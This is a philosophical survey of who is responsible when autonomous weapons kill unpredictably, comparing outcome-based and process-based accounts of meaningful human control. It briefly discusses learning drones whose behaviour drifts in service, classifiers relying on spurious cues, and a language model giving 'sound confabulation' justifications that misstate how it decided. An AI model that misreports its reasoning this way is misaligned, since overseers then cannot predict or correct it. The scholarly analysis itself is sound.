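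This reply requires only rough predictability of outcome. It was enough for the drone's commander to know that the drone might learn to attack the wrong vehicles and that civilians drove through the valley. The commander did not have to foresee anything about trees or milk.

However, a commander might be responsible for taking a risk but not for the death that followed. Suppose that another commander sends an identical drone to a similar valley, where by luck no milk tanker stops under a tree. Both commanders knew the same things and took the same risk. If blame depends only on what people know and choose, they are equally to blame, and Sparrow could say that nobody is responsible for the death itself. But the same puzzle arises with two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian, and few people would say that nobody is responsible for the pedestrian's death.

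Leveringhaus also questions Sparrow's moral premise. According to one tradition in the ethics of killing, it is permissible to attack someone who is liable to attack, for instance because they pose an unjust threat, even if nobody can be held responsible for the attack. This might justify a drone's killing of enemy soldiers, but it cannot justify the death of the milk driver, who threatened nobody.

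In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that control lies in the decision to switch a machine on. In the paper's thought experiment, a person presses a button and an automated factory builds a car. One day a part is missing, and the robots change the design and build a different car instead of stopping. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this. In Calderonio's view, they were executing a program that made them adaptable, and would have done nothing if nobody had pressed the button.

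Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's comparison with parents. Children eventually act without anyone setting them in motion, but an AI system always needs a person to activate it and give it input. A commander who could have left a weapon switched off therefore meets the control condition. The commander can also foresee that an autonomous weapon may make mistakes, even without knowing which ones.

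Pressing the button does not by itself make someone responsible. Someone who starts a car whose brakes then fail without warning has also set events in motion, but nobody would blame them if the car had just passed an inspection. The drone's commander, unlike the driver, knew about the danger, so Calderonio's argument relies on knowledge of risk, as Leveringhaus's does.

The timing of the decision also matters. A commander who relaunches the drone every morning has a month of footage to check before the fatal flight, whereas one who launched it once and left it to recharge itself made the decision before the drone had learned anything about trees. Calderonio is inclined to hold people responsible even for harms that appear months or years later, but admits that this does not fit easily into the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

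### Acceptable rates of failure

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's claim that a weapon's partial autonomy can excuse its commander. They think it obvious that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to a person or machine that is not competent to do it.

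Simpson and Müller accept that robots may sometimes kill civilians without anyone being to blame. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If its limit is five tonnes and a seven-tonne truck makes it collapse, the driver is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if the bridge falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability a "tolerance level".

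For some products, a single failure does not show whether they meet the required level. Suppose an antimalarial drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug exceeds this limit. If the drug is within the limit, the company that sells it may owe the patient compensation, and is in that sense responsible, but it has done nothing blameworthy. Simpson and Müller thus rely on the kind of statistical prediction that Matthias dismissed.

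They still have to explain why it is fair to impose the risk on civilians who have not agreed to it. They adapt an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a one-in-500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
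| Help everyone unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Sacrificing the minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of the rest. Helping everyone unequally is easier to defend, because nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can help in this way. The side that uses them removes the risk to its own soldiers, and civilians on the other side may also be safer than they would be facing a human army.

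Under Simpson and Müller's conditions, a force that includes robots must expose those civilians to a lower risk of being unjustly killed than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Governments that fail to regulate the weapons share the blame for the resulting deaths.

This reply works better for a frozen weapon than for one that learns in service. Suppose regulators allow the drone to hit one civilian vehicle in every 100 strikes. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300 strikes without a mistake to support that figure, but a drone that changes after every strike cannot complete 300 strikes in the same state. After the milk driver's death, nobody could tell from the drone's record whether the strike was a rare, permissible failure or the first sign that the drone had become much more dangerous. However, if the commander had used the drone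 outside its approved conditions, he or she would be to blame whatever its failure rate.

### Sharing responsibility

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that machines, developers and operators share the decisions in autonomous weapons, so no single actor can definitively be held responsible. But several people can each be partly responsible for the same thing, as Schulzke replied to Sparrow in 2013. Commanders already limit what human soldiers may do, and can limit autonomous weapons in similar ways. Schulzke would divide the blame between commanders and developers according to how much each contributed to the wrong, by acting or by failing to act.

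In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman defends a similar view with a real case. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, and three others planned and carried out an attack on a family. They raped a 14-year-old girl, and Green killed her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman holds Green fully to blame for the murders, but also blames his superiors for keeping him on duty. A commander's competence matters as well as their knowledge and intentions.

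The comparison with the drone is imperfect because Green's superiors ignored repeated warnings, whereas a drone may give no sign of what it has learned until it kills somebody. Green could also bear his own share of the blame. If a machine can't, people must either take on its share or accept that nobody bears it.

Taddeo and Blanchard also object that senior officers may know less about a particular weapon and place than the people below them. They add that commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they could have known about the crimes and prevented them, and an unpredictable weapon makes both harder. These objections are strongest if the army keeps poor records. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that an audit trail can provide the evidence needed to hold a commander responsible. The log might show that a drone had attacked only tankers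 under trees for the past week and that an analyst had reported this. It would then be much easier to divide the blame than if the log recorded only the explosions.

### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard proposed their own solution in 2022. They begin with four conditions that a person must meet to be responsible for an effect:

- **Intentionality:** the person intended to bring it about.
- **Causality:** the person's decision or action caused it.
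- **Consequence:** the person understood the effects of the decision, their moral value and the praise or blame that would follow.
- **Choice:** the person was free to choose between different courses of action.

They leave the choice condition aside because it concerns free will in general, and argue that unpredictability undermines the other three. The commander did not intend the drone to attack a milk tanker and could not weigh a consequence that nobody had foreseen. Their case against causality is weaker. They point out that someone may intend an action without intending everything it causes, but this concerns intention, not causality. Launching the drone did help to cause the driver's death, though it may be difficult to trace the cause through the many people who designed, trained and used the drone.

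Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that it would be unfair to impose responsibility for unpredictable harms on anybody, but that people can accept it in advance by making a "moral gambit". Someone who designs, develops or deploys the weapon does everything possible to limit the danger, hopes that nothing unforeseen will happen, and agrees to take the blame if it does. They must do so voluntarily, so an army cannot order an officer to accept the gambit or make it part of the job. The army must also give them the knowledge to make an informed choice, preferably by buying systems whose workings people can interpret, and must have procedures for auditing the weapons and compensating victims.

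Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones, because a person may risk their own moral record but not other people's lives. An unpredictable lethal weapon could kill civilians, whom nobody may target. They argue that it also wrongs soldiers, who may have given up their right not to be killed but still expect the enemy to kill them deliberately, not as the result of a gamble. This last argument may be too broad, since artillery also kills soldiers whom nobody specifically meant to kill.

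Whether a weapon counts as lethal depends on its purpose, not its effects. The tanker drone might therefore count as non-lethal, because its purpose is to destroy fuel. Taddeo and Blanchard would still require the army to reduce the risk of death as far as possible, and a drone that bombs vehicles without checking whether anyone is inside would surely not meet that requirement.

### Accepting blame and deserving it

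Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but has not defaulted themselves. A commander who agrees in advance to answer for anything a drone does may take on a similar liability. It is then fair to expect the commander to explain the decision and accept the consequences. But the agreement does not change what the commander intended or foresaw, so it cannot make a death meet conditions of intention or foresight that it would otherwise fail to meet.

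The agreement does not seem necessary for blame either. A commander who launches the drone knowing the danger, but refuses to accept responsibility for it, is no less blameworthy than one who accepts it. Blame depends on whether the commander took a risk that they should not have taken, as Leveringhaus argues. If the risk was reasonable, accepting blame for the result is closer to strict liability, in which the law holds someone responsible for a harm whether or not they were at fault. Simpson and Müller point out that a person can be strictly liable in law without being morally responsible.

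Liability is still worth having because it can get the driver's family money and require someone to explain why the army used the drone, which is part of what Sparrow thinks relatives are owed. States sometimes pay for harm they did not authorise. Leveringhaus describes how the United States compensated the victims of Robert Bales, a soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians.

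In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) doubts that armed forces would enforce even this much. Someone who accepts moral responsibility for serious damage should normally face a legal, professional or reputational penalty, or the acceptance may mean little. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted the strike was a mistake, but in December it announced that it would not punish anyone. People had chosen the target, so the officers involved could not blame a machine for the choice.

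## Whether moral control requires a known process or a known outcome

Holding a commander responsible for taking a risk assumes that the commander controlled something, even if it was not the weapon's choice of target. On the outcome view, people control a machine if their decisions determine what results from using it, or at least how dangerous it is, even if they do not know how it works. On the process view, how the machine reaches its results also matters, and someone has to understand the machine well enough to answer for those results.

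### Control by giving an order

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives the outcome view an exact form. Under a definition called "robust tracking control", a person controls whether an outcome occurs if three things are true:

1. There is an order that the person can give.
2. If they gave it, the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation.
3. If they did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

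The second condition rules out lucky successes, and the third rules out outcomes that would have happened anyway. A general who orders the sun to rise meets the second condition but not the third, because it would rise anyway. Entering a mission into a machine counts as giving an order, and the definition includes nothing about the steps the machine takes afterwards.

Suppose a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, and it does. If the weapon works reliably, it would have done the same in similar situations, and it would not have bombed the compound without the order. The commander therefore controls whether the weapon bombs the compound, even if nobody can explain how it chose its route.

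In Himmelreich's next, harder case, a commander sends a weapon to patrol a large region and attack any legitimate targets, without staying in contact with it. The weapon finds a target and bombs it. The commander did not control whether it bombed this target, which Himmelreich calls a "particular outcome", because in similar situations it might have found a different target or none. The commander did control a "probabilistic outcome", that the weapon would go out and bomb some target or none, since without the order it would have bombed nothing.

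The same reasoning applies if the weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander wanted it to attack only legitimate targets, but people can control a risk without getting the result they hoped for. Himmelreich compares the commander to the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The head of the team has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless.

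The phrase "some target or none" is too loose, however. Any weapon that goes on patrol is bound to bomb either some target or none, so controlling this outcome amounts to controlling the launch. A commander who launches a careful weapon and one who launches a wild one control the same thing under this description. Himmelreich mentions that the definition could use probabilities instead. For a harm h, they would give the commander something more useful to control:

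added risk = P(h with the order) − P(h without it)

Suppose a patrol by an autonomous weapon has a 2 per cent chance of killing a civilian by day and a 0.5 per cent chance at night, when the roads are emptier. The commander can control the risk by choosing a day patrol, a night patrol or no patrol, without knowing anything about the weapon's software.

The commander still needs to know how often the weapon malfunctions. Himmelreich treats knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility and expects commanders to meet it, partly because armies will test their weapons and tell commanders the malfunction rates. The outcome view therefore depends on test results holding in the field.

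### Regulative and guidance control

Robust tracking control is modelled on regulative control, which includes the freedom to do otherwise. Philosophers contrast this with guidance control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the control people show in what they actually do. In one of its examples, Jones freely shoots Smith, but Black would have forced him to shoot if he had been about to do anything else. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, so he lacked regulative control, but he had guidance control because he acted on his own reasons, without Black's intervention.

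Fischer and Ravizza (2012) argue in *Responsibility for Consequences* that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done anything else, because guidance control is enough for responsibility. *Responsibility Control Omissions* adds that people can sometimes be responsible for a consequence they could not have prevented.

Suppose two units have each prepared a drone to destroy the same bridge, and the second unit will launch if the first does not. The bridge will fall whatever the first commander decides, so the first commander lacks robust tracking control over whether it falls. But a commander who launches the drone for their own reasons may still have guidance control. Himmelreich avoids such cases by assuming that commanders' areas of authority do not overlap, and claims only that robust tracking control is sufficient for control, not that it is necessary.

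Himmelreich uses the stricter kind of control so that people who believe in responsibility gaps cannot object that the standard commanders meet is too easy. But the choice also affects what commanders are responsible for. Himmelreich thinks a commander who sends a weapon on patrol lacks robust tracking control over the bombing of a particular target but seems to have guidance control over it. Someone who accepts Fischer and Ravizza's theory can therefore hold the commander responsible for that bombing. Himmelreich holds the commander responsible only for the risk. He thinks people who say "the commander is responsible for the bombing" are right about how to treat the commander but may be wrong about what the commander is responsible for.

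According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Wolf argues that people can deserve praise for a good action they could not have avoided, but deserve blame for a bad one only if they could have acted well. If she is right, regulative control, the stricter kind, matters most for autonomous weapons, since nearly all the argument about them concerns blame.

### Known limits around an opaque machine

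Robbins (2019) argues in *AI and the path to envelopment* that people can use a machine responsibly without knowing how it makes decisions, as long as they know enough to confine it. In robotics, the "envelope" is the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher works well because its makers put a simple machine in a closed box. A humanoid robot that washed dishes at the sink would face far more situations, and might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

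Robbins thinks people need to know five things about a machine:

- **Training data:** the examples it learned from.
- **Inputs:** the information it can receive, including combinations of data from different sensors.
- **Function:** the job it is supposed to do.
- **Outputs:** everything it can do, including things that are not part of its job.
- **Boundaries:** the physical or virtual space in which it operates.

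For example, a program might take a picture of a mole and label the mole malignant or not malignant. If it does this better than dermatologists, Robbins sees no need for it to explain its answers. AlphaGo is safer still, because it can only output legal moves in Go. Even if it received live video from security cameras all over the world, the worst it could do is play badly.

Unlike Himmelreich's, this kind of control does not depend on knowing how likely each result is. If every possible output is tolerable everywhere the machine may go, nobody has to forecast which one will occur. A weapon is meant to harm people or destroy things, so whether it passes this test depends almost entirely on the limits on where it may go. Robbins suggests that a machine that can fire bullets may be acceptable if it fires only when a user tells it to and stays in a bulletproof room. A weapon confined to the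 open sea comes closer to meeting that condition than one used in a city.

Robbins is sometimes too quick to conclude that an output is harmless. Robbins discusses Cortis, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. If it raises a false alarm, an ambulance makes a wasted journey. If it misses a cardiac arrest, Robbins argues, the caller is no worse off than without the program. But this assumes that the program's silence does not reassure the operator. If it does, a caller whose symptoms would otherwise have worried the operator may wait longer for help.

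People can also learn something about the process from the training data. Developers trained some skin cancer programs mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients, and these programs do worse on darker skin. A doctor who knows about the training data can predict where such a program will do badly without following its calculations.

Robbins would not give some decisions to an opaque machine at all, such as whether to refuse a loan or how long to imprison someone, because the people affected deserve reasons. In 2019, Robbins also thought driverless cars unacceptable on ordinary roads, where nobody could list all their possible inputs. Waymo's later record on city streets suggests that this was too strict, and that a long record in one kind of place can partly make up for the lack of such a list. The trouble Waymo's cars had on freeways supports the underlying idea that a machine should be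 used only where people have reason to trust it.

### Dogs, soldiers and their handlers

Armies have always relied on agents whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, compares an opaque weapon to an extensively trained combat assault dog. A handler who knows the dog well cannot find out exactly why it does something, but can usually tell what it is about to do and when it may misbehave. The same is true of a human soldier sent to explore a tunnel. Wood holds that commanders need to know what the soldier will do in given circumstances, but do not need a complete forecast of what will happen underground.

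Wood illustrates this with a pet dog, Buddy, whose owner can distinguish six kinds of sniffing. If Buddy suspects there is food nearby, it may be wise to put him on a leash. If he knows there is food and is trying to find it first, his owner has to leash him at once, since some human food can kill a dog. A written guide would not help a stranger much, because Buddy sniffs faster when he is sure there is food, and a stranger does not know how fast he normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general far better than the owner and still be worse at predicting Buddy.

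Explaining a machine's decisions is therefore a different skill from predicting them. Wood thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair the machine. A weapon that is unsupervised while operating has nobody to read its explanations, and a supervisor with a few seconds to decide may not have time to read them. Explanations can also mislead. In one experiment Wood cites, researchers mapped which parts of a photograph of a dog counted as evidence for different labels. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked very similar.

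Wood blames the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on failures of teamwork rather than opaque software. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and killed 290 civilians. They were overconfident in their combat system, which also had a poor interface.

Wood accepts that animals and machines differ in many ways, and some of these differences weaken the comparison. A handler gets to know one dog over years, and the dog changes slowly. Wood assumes that the weapons do not learn in service, but a software update could still change a weapon's behaviour overnight without changing its appearance. People can also use what they know about hunger and fear to guess what an unfamiliar dog will do. They have no such knowledge of a classifier that labels a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a speed limit sign. Unlike a dog or a weapon, a soldier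 can ask what an order means and can expect punishment for ignoring it, which helps make soldiers dependable.

### Tracking reasons and tracing results

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, in which people have this control if the mechanism that produces their action is moderately responsive to reasons and is their own. Someone on a powerful drug may fail the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed may fail the second. Unpredictability does not by itself remove guidance control, since a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted a random mechanism and cannot blame the coin for the result.

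Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. They propose two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats and campaigners often used but had not defined in detail.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt, a television viewer sees Roger Federer about to win the Wimbledon final and switches off. Rain has interrupted the match and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final, but Federer does go on to win this year's. The viewer correctly believes that Federer won but does not know it, because the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

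A weapon that tracks the presence of children would detect children near a target if there were any, and would not report them if there were none. It must also call off the attack if the commander would do so because of the children.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but think the army is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but has had too little training to know about the weaknesses. No single person has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

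Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders in 2018 could do what tracing demands. Citing the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they list what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could take it over, and whether staff could switch it off immediately. A rule that makes the general responsible does not ensure that the general can work all this out.

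Himmelreich notes that robust tracking control requires more of the commander, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account requires more of the weapon. A missile that always destroys its target bridge gives the commander robust tracking control over the bridge's destruction. But if refugees start crossing and the missile cannot respond to them, it fails to track a reason that a decent commander would care about.

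Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander planning an unlawful attack knowingly chooses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the weapon under control because it serves the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. The commander is then clearly to blame.

Although this is a process view, neither condition requires anyone to read the weights of a neural network. Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts were different, and tracing requires knowledge of its abilities and possible effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept machine learning systems that are right only some of the time, as long as they are reliable enough for the purpose. But they reject the idea that good results are sufficient regardless of what the system was responding to.

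### Right answers from the wrong cue

The main reason to look beyond results is that a good record may depend on a coincidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow and the huskies were not. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The researchers who built it had picked the photographs to produce this flaw, so the example shows that such a flaw is possible, not that it is common.

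An unseen reason may also be a bad one even if it never causes a mistake. A drone might identify enemy fighters by the traditional dress of an ethnic group, in a valley where everyone who wears it happens to be a fighter. The drone would attack only fighters, but many people would still object to a weapon that treats ethnicity as grounds for killing someone. Their objection does not depend on the drone making mistakes elsewhere, although it probably would.

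A defender of the outcome view could reply that the drone is not prejudiced, because it has no attitudes. Miller (2025) makes the related point that no such weapon can recognise moral innocence, so each has to use a substitute that its sensors can detect, such as whether a two-legged figure is carrying a weapon and wearing a light blue uniform. People can defend using the uniform, which soldiers wear to mark themselves as combatants, but not ethnicity, which nobody chooses in order to join a war. They can make this judgement only if somebody knows which substitute the machine is using.

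Understanding the process helps people correct mistakes, but the third argument for it, that people cannot correct what they do not understand, is too strong. Engineers could add pictures of huskies in snow to the training data and test the classifier again without finding out how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and learned from experience which patients should avoid it. But engineers who do not know the cause of a mistake can't easily tell whether they have removed it. The retrained classifier might stop relying on snow and start relying on pine trees. Wood sees little use for explanations in battle but agrees that they make this kind of repair faster and more effective.

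In the arguments from coincidence and correction, knowledge of the process matters as a way to get better outcomes. If someone could guarantee those outcomes by other means, these arguments would no longer support requiring a known process, and only the objection to bad reasons would remain.

### Control as a matter of degree

Miller takes a middle position on lethal weapons that learn. Unpredictability can reduce people's effective control over such a weapon, but does not necessarily eliminate it. The case for a ban on these weapons should then be that people have too little control over them, not that they have none. Whether the reduction is acceptable depends on several facts about the weapon and its use:

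- whether the weapon can learn and update itself during a mission, or only between missions
- how much force it can use
- how far it can travel and shoot
- how good its sensor data are
- how close civilians are
- what is at stake, such as a country's survival

A drone whose operators cannot fully predict its behaviour might still be acceptable if it carries a small charge a few kilometres to a trench line, long after civilians have left. The same software might not be acceptable in a long-range missile over a town.

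This is more realistic than asking whether a weapon is under control or out of control, but the list mixes different kinds of factors. Learning during a mission, range and the quality of the sensor data affect how much control people have. The size of the charge and the presence of civilians mostly affect how much control they need. A threat to a country's survival doesn't obviously affect either. It may justify taking a greater risk, but it doesn't help the country predict what its drone will do. Miller calls this last factor more problematic than the others. If it counts as a reason to call control "meaningful", an army's control over its weapons could become meaningful because the army had started to lose the war, and the word would no longer describe the relationship between a commander and a weapon.

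Miller distinguishes effective control from control that is meaningful in a wider moral sense. Miller does not think a tolerable level of unpredictability is enough to justify a weapon, and would ban weapons with the human out of the loop but allow some with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions.

### Judging language models by their outputs

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) applies an outcome view to language models in morally important roles, such as running a driverless public bus. A model may give different answers to the same question, so strict predictability is unrealistic. Brophy also considers it undesirable, because moral decisions require flexibility. The paper replaces strict predictability with "moral concordance", meaning that a model's outputs consistently agree with widely accepted moral principles and social norms.

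The outputs don't have to be identical, as long as a person could defend each one ethically. If a passenger collapses, the bus might drive straight to a hospital on one occasion and stop to wait for an ambulance on another. Both may be reasonable, but finishing the route first would not be. The developers could then predict that the bus will do something acceptable, even if they can't predict exactly what it will do. Brophy suggests testing this by having panels of experts compare the models' answers with human judgements.

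Critics may call this moral fakery, since the model only imitates good judgement. Brophy accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous person without being one, but thinks the actor would be good enough if he reliably did what a virtuous person would do. People also often invent their reasons after deciding, so it may be unfair to demand more of machines.

But an actor may not be reliable once he leaves the stage. Experts can check the model's answers only to the cases they think of, and an answer they agree with may depend on a detail they did not notice, as the wolf classifier's did. Brophy accepts that it is debatable whether concordance alone can justify trust, and adds nine other criteria, including resistance to manipulation, openness to correction and "partial transparency".

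Partial transparency allows what Brophy calls "sound confabulation", a well-reasoned justification that may not reflect how the model reached its decision. This could help a passenger decide whether the bus did the right thing, but it is much less useful for predicting what the bus will do next. If the model's justification for stopping is that a passenger looked ill, but it actually stopped because somebody shouted, it may drive on when the next passenger collapses silently.

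Brophy sets aside who is responsible for the model's actions. Moral concordance is therefore a standard for deciding whether to deploy a machine, and a person who relies on it still needs another basis for claiming control. Moral concordance also works best where moral standards are widely shared, which is less often the case in war than on a bus.

### A machine that is right 999 times in 1,000

Suppose a drone has to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones. In 1,000 trials it makes one mistake, and nobody knows how it tells them apart. Allowing for chance, the trials are evidence that it makes fewer than about five mistakes per thousand in similar conditions.

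Under a strict reading of robust tracking control, the commander does not control whether the drone avoids civilian trucks, because the drone fails to avoid them in at least one similar situation. By that standard, a marksman who hits the target 999 times in 1,000 does not control whether he hits it, which is hard to believe. The definition would be more plausible if it required the outcome in nearly all similar situations, with a threshold that depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow this kind of threshold for tracking.

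A more serious difficulty is deciding which situations are similar. The drone's mistakes may be scattered at random, or it may have learned that military trucks are muddy, and its one mistake was a muddy farm truck. The trials took place in the dry season, when civilian trucks are nearly always clean, but after heavy rain half of them are muddy. If 600 of the next 1,000 trucks after such rain are civilian, a drone that relies on mud will mistake 300 of them for military trucks, and its accuracy will fall from 99.9 to 70 per cent.

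A commander who does not know which cue the machine uses cannot tell whether rain matters, and so does not know in which conditions its past record still applies. Someone who holds the outcome view therefore has reason to care about process too, because knowing how a machine works is one of the best ways to find out when its past results will continue.

Robbins could also recommend keeping the drone within the conditions of its trials, which would mean grounding it when it rains, and the commander would not need to know why. But the trials also took place at certain times of day, with certain models of truck and at certain heights, and nobody can hold every condition fixed. Knowing the cue shows which conditions matter. An experienced handler of the kind Wood describes might notice that the drone behaved oddly in the rain, though perhaps only after it had attacked somebody.

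Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions imply that a drone that relies on mud is outside meaningful human control even in the dry season, when it is nearly always right. This seems too strong if the drone sorts photographs and a person can correct its mistakes. It is easier to accept for a weapon, because a single storm could lead to a massacre and the commander has no reason to check the weather.

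### A transparent machine in an unknown environment

A hypothetical unmanned boat torpedoes any ship more than 100 metres long. Its sensors measure length perfectly, and its program is only a few lines long. If a commander releases it in a strait without knowing which ships pass through, it may sink an enemy destroyer, a ferry or a hospital ship.

Like someone who lays a mine, the commander knows the boat's rule but not what will set it off. Being able to say what the boat would do to any given ship, as Wood recommends, therefore does not help. Under Himmelreich's definition, the commander controls whether the boat goes out and sinks some ship or none. The commander does not know how large the added risk is and cannot learn it from the program. Robbins would say that the commander knows the boat's inputs, function and outputs but has not set boundaries that make them safe.

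The boat also fails the tracking condition, even though it is fully transparent. A ship's length has little to do with whether anyone may attack it, and the boat would behave the same way if the ship were full of patients. The boat probably meets the tracing condition, because the commander understands what it can do, knows that it may sink a ferry, and can expect other people's anger if it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can therefore explain why control is missing without blaming a lack of understanding, which confirms that their process view is not a demand for transparency.

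With a transparent system, the commander does know what to find out. The boat attacks only ships over 100 metres long, so a list of the ships of that length due in the strait would be enough to forecast which ones it would attack. If the commander learned that the port authority had closed the strait to everyone except the enemy navy, the commander would have good control over the outcome without any change to the boat. The commander of the truck-hunting drone could have a complete list of the trucks on the road and still not know which ones it would attack, unless the list recorded which were muddy.

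### How finely to describe an outcome

Himmelreich imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer switches it on and the first captive dies. The killer controlled whether a captive died, but not which one. Nobody would accept that lack of control as an excuse, so in this case control over a coarsely described outcome is enough.

But a coarser description always makes an outcome easier to foresee. If A cannot happen without B, then:

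P(A) ≤ P(B)

Suppose a commander launches a drone against fuel tankers, with a 99 per cent chance that something will explode and a 2 per cent chance that the drone will hit a civilian vehicle and kill its driver. If 1,000 civilian drivers are equally likely to be the victim, the chance that the drone will kill a particular one is one in 50,000. A single strike may cause both the explosion, which the commander can foresee with near certainty, and that driver's death, which the commander can hardly foresee at all. People can therefore argue that the commander had control, or did not, by choosing how specifically to describe the outcome.

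The same problem arises in arguments about free will, where philosophers distinguish a consequence-particular, such as this very death with its actual causes, from a consequence-universal, such as the fact that somebody dies, however it comes about. *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences* criticises some of Fischer and Ravizza's examples for relying on consequence-particulars when the argument needs consequence-universals. Whether a person could have prevented "the death" may depend on which of the two the phrase refers to.

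Some descriptions of an outcome are clearly too coarse to guide a commander's decision. Himmelreich, like Leveringhaus, points out that commanders can foresee that a weapon might attack the wrong people. That may be enough to hold a commander responsible for the launch, but it does not help the commander decide whether to launch, because it is equally true of the safest and the most dangerous weapons. "The drone destroys its target" is also too coarse, because it omits everyone else the drone may kill. To avoid harm, the commander needs at least a rough idea of how likely each kind of harm is and how the odds change with time, place and choice of weapon.

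Moral control usually does not require predicting which person will die. Artillery officers seldom know whom their shells will kill, but people still consider them in control of their guns.

A reasonable rule would be that a description is detailed enough if it separates results that give the commander different reasons for or against the attack. In Himmelreich's example, both captives are innocent, so the reason not to kill is the same for each, and "one of them dies" covers everything that matters to the killer's decision. If one captive were about to set off a bomb in a crowded station, the same words would cover both a justified killing and the murder of an innocent captive. Someone deciding whether to switch on the machine would then need to know the chance of each.

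Himmelreich leaves open how unlikely a result can be and still count as part of the outcome the commander controls, and the rule helps to answer this too. If the drone's strike ignites an unmapped gas pipe and kills a family a kilometre away, the launch caused their deaths. But a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident would not have given the commander a reason to act differently, unless the drone was going to fly a great many missions. A 2 per cent chance of killing a civilian driver would have given the commander a reason, and the commander needed to know about that chance even without knowing who the driver would be.

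The rule alone cannot settle the matter, because people disagree about which reasons count. Someone who thinks soldiers may attack any enemy combatant needs to know only whether a weapon will hit combatants or civilians. But someone who thinks each person killed must have done something to become liable to attack also needs to know whether the weapon will hit a volunteer or a conscript who has never fired a shot. On this second view, a weapon that could tell soldiers from civilians perfectly might still leave its commander without enough control.

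## Ethical arguments for and against autonomous weapons

A commander who can control how much risk a weapon creates still has to decide whether to take that risk. Critics of autonomous weapons think taking it is usually wrong because nobody can predict well enough what the weapons will do. Defenders reply that people often can, or that saving lives matters more than predicting how a weapon will save them. Both sides rely on the difference between predicting a weapon's behaviour and predicting its results, but they do not always say which they mean.

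### Recklessness

Leveringhaus thinks philosophers have spent too much time on imaginary weapons that work perfectly and too little on accidents. Because machines cannot yet reliably tell combatants from civilians, Leveringhaus expects armed forces to send autonomous weapons mainly against objects such as tanks, submarines and radar stations. Civilians would still be in danger, because an autonomous tank might run someone over on the way to its target, or a submarine might mistake a refugee boat for an enemy vessel. A robot that keeps learning during an occupation might treat all children as threats because one child threw a rock at it.

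In outline, the argument is:

1. It is reckless to knowingly expose civilians to a serious risk without a good enough reason.
2. Autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable, and the people who deploy them know this.
3. In most of the places where states have fought over the past 25 years, an unpredictable weapon is a serious risk to civilians.
4. Therefore, deploying autonomous weapons is reckless, with few exceptions.

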